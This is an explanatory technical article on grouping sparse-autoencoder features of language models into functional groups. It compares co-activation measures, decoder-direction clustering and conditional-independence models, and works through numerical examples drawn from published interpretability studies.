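# Finding functional groups of sparse-autoencoder features from conditional co-activation statistics

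## Sparse autoencoders and the record of which features fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active features. Researchers use it mostly on language models, whose internal activity is a long vector of numbers that mean little individually. Ideally each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge, but many features make sense only alongside others. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one feature that fires on cold weather and another that fires on extreme heat. The model appears to represent temperature, which neither feature captures alone. A functional group is a set of features that together represent one concept or serve one use in the model. No list of such groups exists, so researchers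 try to infer them from statistics on which features fire together and which still do so after accounting for the other features.

### From an activation vector to a code and back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes an activation vector for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries. Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If only a few concepts are present on any one token, the activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large set, and researchers can try to learn that set from data.

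An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a code $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, so the multiplication gives every feature a score. The function $\sigma$ then sets negative scores to zero, and in some designs many of the positive ones too. What remains is the code, the list of feature activations for that token, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

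$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The full set of features learned for one layer is the dictionary. (Papers also call a feature a latent or an atom.)

In the original design, training adjusts all these weights to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

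over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which for non-negative activations is just their sum. Without it, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, warn, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything meaningful. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Ideally, training would penalise the number of active features, known as the L0 norm. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The L1 norm in the formula is an imperfect substitute. Training can lower the L1 penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so designers usually fix those directions at length one. The L1 norm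 also penalises how strongly features fire, which pulls activations towards zero even when a feature is clearly present.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty so that training could concentrate on reconstruction. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so every token has exactly $k$ active features, regardless of how much information it carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, considered this too rigid. Their encoder keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so $k$ becomes the average number per token. In their tests, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. The low counts came largely from the beginning-of-text marker, where there is little to represent. After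 training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's active features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

The choice of design matters when counting co-activations, or cases where two features are active on the same token. TopK fixes the number of active features, so a feature that enters the code displaces another. Under L1, or under BatchTopK with its fixed threshold, whether a feature is active depends on its own value, and the number of active features can vary.

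### A table that is nearly all zeros

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with $k = 64$ and 32,768 features, eight times the dimension of the activation vector. We call this SAE the Llama dictionary. Its reconstructions account for about 86% of the variance in the activations. A feature's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. The mean firing rate here is 64/32,768, or about 0.2%.

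Running a million tokens of text through the model and stacking the SAE codes produces a table with a million rows, one per token, and 32,768 columns, one per feature. About 64 million of its nearly 33 billion cells are nonzero, and those in a given column show every token on which that feature fired. Every method for grouping features by conditional co-activation starts from such a table.

Firing rates vary widely around the mean. Some features, called dead features, never or almost never fire. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 65% of them did not fire once in ten million tokens. With better training, Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. A feature that never fires has no activations to correlate with those of other features,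 and one that fires only three times has too few to be of much use.

Many analyses then simplify the table by binarising it. Each activation becomes an on/off value,

$$s_i = 1 \ \text{ if } z_i > 0, \qquad s_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

and the firing rate of feature $i$ is the average of $s_i$ down its column. (Bhalla and colleagues write $+1$ and $-1$ for on and off, which changes the scale of later formulas and nothing of substance.) On/off data are easy to count, and well-understood probability models exist for them. The price is that all information about strength disappears.

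This matters more for some features than others. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues describe responds most strongly to mentions of the bridge, and weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Binarising gives a weak response to another landmark the same weight as a strong response to the bridge, so the co-activation counts for this feature partly reflect tourism in general. A cut-off above zero would partly fix this. Templeton and colleagues had observed that rounding weak activations down to zero could make features more specific with little loss in reconstruction quality. TopK and BatchTopK already do something similar, because they keep only the largest activations.

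No cut-off helps when the information is in how strongly a feature fires. If a few shared features represented temperature by how strongly each one fired, the on/off table would show the same few features on at every temperature. A reader could tell that the features fire together, but not what the temperature was. Gao and colleagues had a related problem when they scored explanations of features by on/off agreement alone. Features that fired on a very large share of tokens seemed easy to explain, for trivial reasons, and the team proposed a second score that uses the actual values but takes more computation.

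### Why single features disappoint

How a sparse autoencoder divides concepts into features depends on the size of its dictionary, contrary to the early hope that each feature would represent one concept. A small dictionary may have a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, while a larger one has separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. This is called feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes it to the method's assumption that activations are sparse sums of parts, which leads dictionary learning to split a hierarchy of concepts whether or not the model keeps that hierarchy intact.

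It is less clear how much of a large dictionary consists of split concepts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input, at about 4,000 and 32,000 features. The number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size, and the paper attributed this to splitting rather than new discoveries, based on a follow-up check. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) had found a more mixed result for SAEs by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features could only replace ones the smaller dictionary already had, while others improved its performance and so captured something it had missed. Larger dictionaries therefore add some new content as well as split concepts, in proportions that probably vary with the model and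 the method.

Splitting also distorts tests of what a feature does. If a concept's direction in the model is the sum of two decoder directions, a method that scores each direction separately attributes only part of the concept's effect to each, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows with a short calculation. Both may then fall below a threshold that a single undivided feature would have passed. Duplicates are a cruder form of splitting, in which two features have nearly the same direction and meaning. Barez and colleagues note that duplicates tend to fire together. Subtler faults include absorption, where a concept's feature does not fire on some of the concept's instances, and hedging, where one feature merges several correlated features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews both.

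An SAE's features also change when it is retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the small model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token, and checked how often each feature of one run had a close match in the other 95. About 52% had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to a plateau of about 8%. SAEs with an L1 penalty had very few unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations noticeably less well. The two studies' percentages are not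 directly comparable because the studies differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the unstable features in the GPT-2 study contributed little to reconstruction and together spanned nearly the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided that region differently. Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar across SAE designs. Decoder directions from different SAEs matched poorly, but the codes lined up well when the comparison used only inputs about one continuous concept. A collection of features can therefore be reproducible even when its individual features are not. That is a good reason to study collections, though it leaves open whether co-activation statistics can find the right ones.

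Steering gives another reason to study groups of features, though the evidence is weaker. To steer a model, a researcher adds a feature's decoder direction to the activations and observes how the output changes. Steering with a single feature is often ineffective or brittle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many concepts lie along curves in activation space and that each feature covers a stretch of the curve, so a push along one feature's straight line soon leaves the curve. When they moved activations step by step between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. But they built those paths from principal components (the main axes of variation in the activations) rather than SAE features. The experiment therefore supports the claim that concepts lie along curves, but does not test whether curvature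 is why single-feature steering fails or whether steering with a group would work better.

### Correlation and conditional independence

Finding groups in the table means deciding which columns depend on each other, and "depend" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a neighbour hangs out laundry on half of all days, and a café on the same street puts out its tables on half of all days. If the two were independent, both would happen on a quarter of days, but a diary shows both on 34% of days. The excess, $0.34 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.09$, is the covariance of the two on/off variables, which is the rate at which the events occur together minus the rate expected under independence. Because covariance depends on how common the events are, it is usually divided by the two standard deviations (0.5 each here) to get the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and here is $0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36$.

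Half the days are sunny. The neighbour and the café each act with probability 0.8 on a sunny day and 0.2 on a dull day, regardless of what the other does. Laundry and tables therefore coincide on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of sunny days and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of dull days, which average to the diary's 34%. The two are correlated overall but conditionally independent given the weather, meaning that for anyone who already knows the weather, the laundry provides no further information about the tables.

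For SAE features, the rest of the code plays the part of the weather. Features $a$ and $b$ are conditionally independent when

$$P(s_a, s_b \mid \text{rest}) = P(s_a \mid \text{rest})\; P(s_b \mid \text{rest})$$

for every possible state of the remaining features, of which the Llama dictionary has 32,766. Bhalla and colleagues prefer this criterion to plain covariance because two features may be correlated only through a third feature, or through something like the topic of the text. The third feature has its own column in the table, and an analysis can hold it fixed. The topic has one only if some feature happens to track it.

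## What makes a set of features a functional group

Two features can have largely unrelated meanings and still be dependent after an analysis accounts for all the others. Researchers who cluster SAE features also use "group" to mean at least five different things, which produce different patterns in the table of codes.

### Five kinds of group

Near-duplicates are the simplest. They should fire on almost the same tokens, so either one predicts the other.

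Features related to the same topic fire in the same documents but often on different tokens. For example, features specific to the words "defendant" and "verdict" would both fire often in a court report, but rarely on the same token. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and recorded which features fired in an SAE with about 16,000 features. Sorting the features into two clusters separated code and mathematics from English prose. Using three clusters also separated short messages and dialogue from prose that was mostly long scientific papers. Clusters this broad contain far too many features to represent one concept.

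Features for parent and child concepts co-activate asymmetrically. If a feature for dogs fires on 1% of tokens and one for poodles on 0.05%, the dog feature should be on whenever the poodle feature is, while the poodle feature is on for only 5% of the dog feature's tokens. Siblings such as poodle and beagle mostly exclude each other. Absorption breaks the parent-child pattern, because a dog feature that fails to fire on poodles never fires with the poodle feature.

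Features that jointly represent a continuous quantity, such as temperature or hue, may fire together, one at a time, or in a mixture of the two, depending on how the SAE divides the quantity among them.

Finally, a group may be a set of features whose joint removal changes one behaviour of the model, such as its answers to questions about dates. These features need not fire in any particular pattern, since a model could use one at the start of a question and another at the end for the same calculation. Co-activation can suggest candidates for such a group, but confirming one requires intervening on the model.

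### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues mainly study continuous quantities. In their account, a concept can be a curve or a curved surface (both are manifolds), and an activation vector is the sum of one point from each of the few concepts present. Hue, for example, could be a circle. One angle gives the position on the circle, but it takes two directions to span the plane the circle lies in. The number of directions, called the embedding dimension $k$, determines how many features are enough to represent the concept.

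In capture, a small fixed set of about $k$ features spans the space containing the surface, and the whole set fires at every point on it. Suppose two features with perpendicular decoder directions represent a hue $\theta$ through the activations

$$z_1 = 2 + \cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = 2 + \sin\theta.$$

Both are positive for every hue, so the two features are on together whenever the concept is present. (The 2s matter. SAE activations can't be negative, so two features reach only the wedge between their directions, and a circle around the origin would not fit inside it.)

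In shattering, each feature covers its own region with hardly any overlap. One fires on reds, another on yellows, and so on around the circle, which takes many more than $k$ features. Dilution also takes many more than $k$, but several features fire at each point, and the active subset changes gradually along the surface. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describe a small example of this overlap in Gemma 2 2B, where a "some of" feature and an "all of" feature fire together on phrases with meanings in between. The text tends to read "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger.

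The three regimes predict different signs of dependence. Bhalla and colleagues measure dependence with couplings, one number $J_{ab}$ for each pair of features, which is positive if one feature's firing makes the other more likely with all the rest held fixed, and negative if it makes the other less likely. Capture should give positive couplings throughout the group and shattering negative ones. Dilution should give a mixture, positive between features that cover the same region and negative between features that cover distant ones. Their summary of a group $G$ is its signed cohesion, the average sign over all pairs:

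$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b \,\in\, G} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of features in the group. For a chosen threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the group counts as capture if $|G|$ is about $k$ and $\rho \geq \tau$. If $|G|$ is much larger than $k$, the group counts as shattering when $\rho \leq -\tau$ and as dilution when $\rho$ is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

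On the hue circle with $k = 2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the two features above form one pair with a positive coupling, so $\rho = 1$. Six features that each cover a separate sixth of the circle form 15 pairs, all with negative couplings, so $\rho = -1$. If the arcs are wider, so that each feature overlaps its two neighbours, and only neighbours have positive couplings, then six pairs are positive and nine are negative. This gives $\rho = (6-9)/15 = -0.2$, which is dilution.

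The score has two weaknesses. With twelve features in the same kind of overlapping ring, 12 of the 66 pairs are positive and 54 negative, so $\rho$ falls to about $-0.64$ and the group counts as shattered, although neighbours still overlap. A large set of unrelated features, with every coupling at zero, scores 0 and counts as diluted. Signed cohesion can therefore describe a group already found, but it can't show that a set of features is a group.

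Bhalla and colleagues find groups by clustering features on the absolute size of their couplings, so strong exclusion links two features as much as strong co-firing does. They expect this to give clear clusters under capture and shattering but not under dilution, which is where they place the SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

An alternative is to build the groups into training. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers for vision models. These apply the sparsity constraint to blocks of directions instead of single directions. Every direction in an active block is available, so one block can represent a whole colour circle, to use an example from *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026). The recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. However, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) cites tests on synthetic data in which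 one factor still split across two blocks, and it uses labelled objects during training to reduce such splits.

### Monday, the court and the comma

The mutual exclusion that marks a family of features is detectable only within a context that its members share. Features specific to "Monday" and "Tuesday" never fire on the same token, but neither do features specific to "Monday" and "mitochondria", which are unrelated. Suppose each weekday feature fires on 1,000 tokens in a million. If the Monday and Tuesday features were independent, they would be expected to coincide once, so a count of zero is unsurprising. But suppose the dictionary also has a feature that fires on all 7,000 weekday tokens. Among those tokens, independence predicts about 143 coincidences, so a count of zero is strong evidence of exclusion.

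Real dictionaries may not have such a convenient background feature. In GPT-2, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of eight features, one for each day of the week and a hub that connected them. The hub fired alongside a day's own feature when the word had no space before it. Examined alone, it looked like a second Tuesday feature. Their method links features that fire on the same tokens, so it could not have joined the seven days without the hub.

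It is also doubtful that weekdays are a continuous quantity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B around a ring fitted through the seven days. At layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28 it changed more smoothly, so the smooth Wednesday-to-Thursday transition that Bhalla and colleagues saw at layer 19 may partly depend on the layer. The gaps between days also did not appear to encode the time of day. Moving halfway to a neighbouring day shifted the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. If weekdays are seven separate states, an SAE with one feature for each has described them correctly rather than shattered a continuous quantity, but the couplings would be negative whether weekdays are separate or continuous.

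Another difficulty is choosing the length of text over which to count co-activations. Features specific to "court" and "judge" exclude each other on single tokens but often co-occur within blocks of 256 tokens. The same is probably true of "Monday" and "Tuesday", since a text that mentions one weekday often mentions another. The sign of the association would then be the same for both pairs at either length, so it could not distinguish a family of values, such as the weekdays, from words that share a topic. Holding a feature for legal text fixed, if there is one, might remove the link between "court" and "judge". But a link that survived would not show that the model uses the two features for the same purpose. To test that, a researcher would have to remove each feature separately, then both together, and compare the effects on the model's output.

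A feature that fires in almost every block will co-occur often with other features even when it is unrelated to them. Nearly every block of 256 tokens contains a comma, so suppose a comma feature is on in 99% of blocks. It is then on in about 99% of the blocks where "court" fires and about 99% of the blocks where it doesn't, so the covariance between the two features is zero. Bhalla and colleagues' model has a separate parameter for each feature's own firing rate, which accounts for this kind of frequent co-occurrence and leaves the couplings small.

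### Grouping features by decoder direction

Grouping features by comparing their decoder directions requires no text and no counting of co-activations, and there is a reasonable argument that it should work. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, consider a concept that occupies a plane. Two features could span the plane, but both would have to fire, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is therefore likely to learn many directions within the plane, with neighbours close together. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if perpendicular. Linking every pair of features whose similarity exceeds some threshold joins the whole set through its chain of neighbours, even when features on opposite sides are dissimilar.

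In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this kind of tiling in SAEs trained on points from a circle. The loss kept falling as they added features that each covered a smaller arc. With 24 evenly spaced features, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of about 0.97. But the SAEs did not tile the toy data when its distance from the origin also varied. The argument therefore depends on a concept's exact shape, which is largely unknown for real models.

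The method has nonetheless found real structure. Engels and colleagues clustered the features of GPT-2 SAEs and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. Three of the 1,000 clusters showed weekdays, months and years arranged in circles. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for how poorly a cluster breaks down into independent or mutually exclusive parts. They also found weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and tested whether the model uses them. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", changing only the position on the weekday circle in early layers altered the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. At layer 8, intervening on a circle in the plane found by clustering had about three quarters of the effect of intervening on one fitted directly to the activations. This is good evidence that clustering found something the model uses in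 its computation, although the intervention moved activations within a plane and did not remove the features themselves.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for groups of features whose directions lie in a common low-dimensional space, even if those directions are not similar to one another. In an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B, he found 13 candidate groups of 4 to 26 features whose combined contributions seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as they might if the model were tracking the probabilities of three or four possibilities. He then tested whether position within that shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two tests, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. In steering experiments, however, the random groups scored about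 as high as most of the candidates. Levinson treats a group that only tiles a shared variable as an artefact, whereas Bhalla and colleagues consider tiling an ordinary way for an SAE to represent a concept, so the same set of features could fail his test and meet their definition.

Decoder directions also reflect topic. Li and colleagues compared clusters based on cosine similarity with their co-occurrence clusters, and the two agreed 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance. The agreement is therefore not a coincidence, but it could still be loose. A rough match is enough for some purposes. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) sorts every model's features into the same number of clusters by decoder direction, so that a model with more features doesn't get more chances to match a cell type by luck.

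But directions alone can't determine which features form a group. In the captured hue circle above, the two features have a cosine similarity of zero. More generally, Bhalla and colleagues prove that, given an idealised encoder and an accurate reconstruction, $k$ features that span a surface's space will capture it if all cosine similarities in the dictionary are below $1/(2k-1)$, which is one third for a circle. Their guarantee therefore covers groups whose members point in clearly different directions, which a search for similar directions is likely to miss. Levinson's approach doesn't solve this problem either, because any two directions span a plane, so two features that capture a circle look no different from two unrelated features.

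Co-activation can also miss features that belong in a group. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of features that fired on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". They trained a probe to find the direction in the model's activations that marks number words, and the SAE feature closest to that direction responds most strongly to "one". This feature rarely fired with the other number-word features, so their co-occurrence method left it out of the cluster, even though its decoder direction suggested that it belonged there.

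## Raw co-activation and what it confuses

The simplest way to look for groups is to count how often two features fire together and compare the count with a baseline. Suppose that in a million tokens a feature for medical terms fires 2,000 times and a feature for abbreviations 1,000 times, and that they coincide on 400 tokens, such as "MRI". Every token then falls into one of four cells:

| | Abbreviation on | Abbreviation off |
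|---|---|---|
| **Medical on** | $n_{11}$ = 400 | $n_{10}$ = 1,600 |
| **Medical off** | $n_{01}$ = 600 | $n_{00}$ = 997,400 |

The usual measures of co-activation are all formulas in these four counts.

### Four measures from one table

The conditional firing probability is the share of one feature's tokens on which the other also fires. With $a$ for the medical feature and $b$ for abbreviations,

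$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}} = \frac{400}{2{,}000} = 0.2,$$

while $P(a \mid b)$ is 400/1,000, or 0.4. The two directions can hint at logical relations. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, computed both for features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2. One feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two features in the layer below, both related to the Baltic region, had fired too, which resembles an AND gate.

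Jaccard overlap divides the coincidences by the number of tokens on which at least one of the features fires:

$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{400}{2{,}600} \approx 0.15$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to on/off variables:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} \approx 0.28$$

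Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed rate of coincidence with the rate under independence, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} = \log_2 \frac{0.0004}{0.002 \times 0.001} = \log_2 200 \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

Independence predicts two coincidences here, and there are 200 times as many.

Li and colleagues tried three other measures besides phi and Jaccard. The Dice score ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard, and the overlap coefficient is the larger of the two conditional probabilities. The third, simple matching, is the share of cases where the two features agree, including those where both are off. It is nearly useless on single tokens because almost all features are off almost all the time. Two features that fire on 1,000 tokens each and never fire together score 0.9980, slightly higher than the medical pair's 0.9978.

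### Common features and rare ones

The four main measures disagree about which pairs are related. Here they are for the medical pair and four other invented pairs, all in a million tokens:

| Pair ($a$, $b$) | $P(b \mid a)$ | $P(a \mid b)$ | $\phi$ | Jaccard | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, abbreviation | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 7.6 |
| Two unrelated features, each on half of all tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
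| Dog, poodle | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 6.6 |
| Two features that fire three times each and coincide once | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 16.8 |
| Monday, Tuesday | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 0 | −∞ |

Conditional probability ranks an unrelated feature that fires on half of all tokens as more closely related to the medical feature than the abbreviation feature is. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they looked for correlated features across whole documents in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Conditional probability doesn't correct for how common each feature is, and it gave high scores to so many pairs that they found it hard to choose a cut-off. They mainly used normalised PMI instead, which divides PMI by $-\log_2 P(a,b)$ so that two features that only ever fire together score 1. Conditional probability still did well in a small comparison by Bhalla and colleagues,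 so the problem doesn't necessarily ruin every analysis.

Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard overlap because a few of their features fired on many tokens. Jaccard stops a common feature from appearing close to every rare one. However, two common features still overlap by chance, and the unrelated pair in the table scores more than twice as high as the medical pair. Jaccard also gives nested pairs low scores, such as 0.05 for dog and poodle, because one feature is much more common than the other.

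Some of the most connected features in Clarke and colleagues' data had little to do with meaning. They probably recorded a token's position in the text, since their decoder directions resembled GPT-2's position embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B, the token marking the beginning of each text activated so many features at once that the team had to exclude such tokens from the counts.

PMI and phi correct for features that fire often, but they can give misleadingly high scores to pairs of very rare features. Two features that fire three times each and coincide once score higher than the medical pair on PMI, phi and Jaccard because of that single token. Normalising PMI doesn't help much, since the rare pair still scores 0.84 against the medical pair's 0.68. Pairs that rarely coincide are also numerous. Between two neighbouring layers of GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues found that 86% of feature pairs coincided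 ten times or fewer in ten million tokens, and they warned that correlations based on so few coincidences might be spurious.

### Exclusion barely registers

Correlation has a further weakness with rare features, which is that it can hardly go below zero. Suppose the features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" each fire on 0.1% of tokens and never coincide. Their covariance is $0 - 0.001 \times 0.001$, and dividing by the variance of either feature gives

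$$\phi = \frac{-0.001 \times 0.001}{0.001 \times 0.999} \approx -0.001.$$

Features that never fire together have the lowest phi possible at these firing rates, whereas a pair that always fired together would have a phi of 1. If a pair fired together twice in a million tokens, when chance predicts once, its phi would be about as far above zero as the phi of a pair that never fires together is below it. At the Llama dictionary's mean firing rate of 0.2%, the lowest possible phi is still only about −0.002.

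Mutual exclusion between features distinguishes a shattered concept. But a method that links strongly correlated features will never link the Monday feature directly to the Tuesday feature, however perfectly they exclude each other.

PMI has the opposite problem. It is minus infinity for every pair that never coincides, including unrelated rare pairs that haven't coincided only by chance. More text helps to distinguish these from mutually exclusive pairs. In ten million tokens, independence predicts ten coincidences for two features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. That would be strong evidence against independence for one pair chosen in advance, but the Llama dictionary has about 537 million pairs. If all its features fired independently at this rate, about 24,000 pairs would still never coincide.

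The same difficulty affects a result from Clarke and colleagues, who compared observed coincidences with the number expected under independence. Many pairs coincided less often than expected and some more often. The excess is easier to interpret than the shortfall, because if the expected count is 0.2, zero is technically a shortfall but also by far the most likely result for two independent features.

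### Tokens, sentences and documents

Counting by document instead of by token can reverse the sign of the weekday correlation. Suppose the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length. The Monday feature fires in 200 of them, the Tuesday feature in 200, and both in 120. Independence predicts 40 shared documents, so

$$\phi = \frac{0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5.$$

By token, the same firings give −0.001.

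Longer units also make every feature more common. In the Gemma dictionary that Li and colleagues studied, 41 features are active on an average token, for a mean firing rate of 0.25%. If a feature with that rate fired at random moments, it would be active in nearly half of all 256-token blocks. Real features fire in bursts, so the true share is lower, but common features are still a bigger problem in longer units.

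Counting by document also hides where in the document the features fired. Jiang and colleagues found that some of their correlated pairs mostly fired on the same token or on consecutive tokens. In some cases, two features with different labels referred to the same concept. They removed such pairs as trivial, although someone looking for near-duplicates would want to keep them.

### Clusters, chapters and subjects

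In 2024, Li and colleagues counted co-activation in blocks of 256 tokens and tested whether a feature's decoder direction could predict its cluster. A simple classifier trained on 80% of the features did better on the rest than one given random directions, by 74 standard deviations. Every co-activation measure they tried found a cluster for code and mathematics, and phi agreed best with the decoder directions. This agreement is a reason to prefer phi for mapping broad topics, but it is weaker evidence about which measure is best for finding functional groups, because their members may point in quite different directions.

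Clarke and colleagues counted co-activations by token and found much smaller clusters. They built a graph of Jaccard overlaps and deleted the weakest links until no connected cluster had more than 200 features. Most features ended up alone. One cluster of five features in GPT-2 fired inside shortened web links, with different features active at different distances from the start of the random string. Other clusters seemed to reflect ambiguity. For example, features for different uses of "how" fired together when a phrase could be either a question or a statement. A cluster for the months lacked May, although the dictionary had a feature for it, much as the number-word cluster lacked "one".

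These examples came from a manual search, so they may not be typical of such clusters. The team also compared seven dictionaries for GPT-2, from 768 to 49,152 features, and found that co-occurrence became rarer and clusters smaller as the dictionary grew. They took this as a sign that features in large dictionaries are more independent. Splitting could also explain part of the decline, since features that divide a concept into separate regions fire together less often but still belong to the same group.

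In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) used raw counts to organise features by subject. They ran a biology textbook through one of Google's Gemma models and discarded features that were not specific to biology, partly by comparing activations with those on a history and a geology textbook. They counted a remaining feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passed a threshold, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence of that unit. They then built one graph for each of the four units from the Jaccard overlaps between features.

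In the sentence graph, chapters on inheritance, biotechnology and the respiratory system occupied different regions, and the parts of the respiratory chapter overlapped but peaked in different places. The sentence and paragraph graphs matched the book's structure best. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they used chapter information in filtering, though not to build the graph.

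Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a type of SAE in which each feature's activation fades over several tokens instead of vanishing at once. For each feature, they counted how often every other feature fired within 16 tokens of it and divided by the number expected by chance, which is PMI without the logarithm. They took the eight highest-scoring features as its partners. In the examples they show, the groups covered subjects such as sports, clinical studies and family.

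They then followed exam questions on one subject with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature's partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and random features with similar firing rates and fading times showed none. Nearby co-activation therefore finds features that follow a subject through a text. But when Luo and colleagues used the earlier activity of a feature's partners to improve an ordinary SAE's reconstructions, the partners helped only slightly more than random features whose directions overlapped just as much. Features with the most similar directions helped more. Partners seem to share a subject but little information about the activation vector.

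### The link through a third feature

Two features can be correlated only because both fire on the same subject. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 blocks of text are legal, and the dictionary has a feature that is on in exactly those 1,000. Features for "court" and "judge" fire only in legal blocks, each in half of them and independently of the other within them. They fire together in 250 blocks. If they were independent across all 10,000 blocks, we would expect them to fire together in only 25, so phi is 0.47, well above the score of the medical pair. Within the legal blocks, the expected count under independence is exactly 250, so the correlation is zero.

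Two features with a direct link could have produced the same four counts. No formula that uses only these counts, including phi, Jaccard, PMI and conditional probability, can distinguish the two cases. More text would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading correlation.

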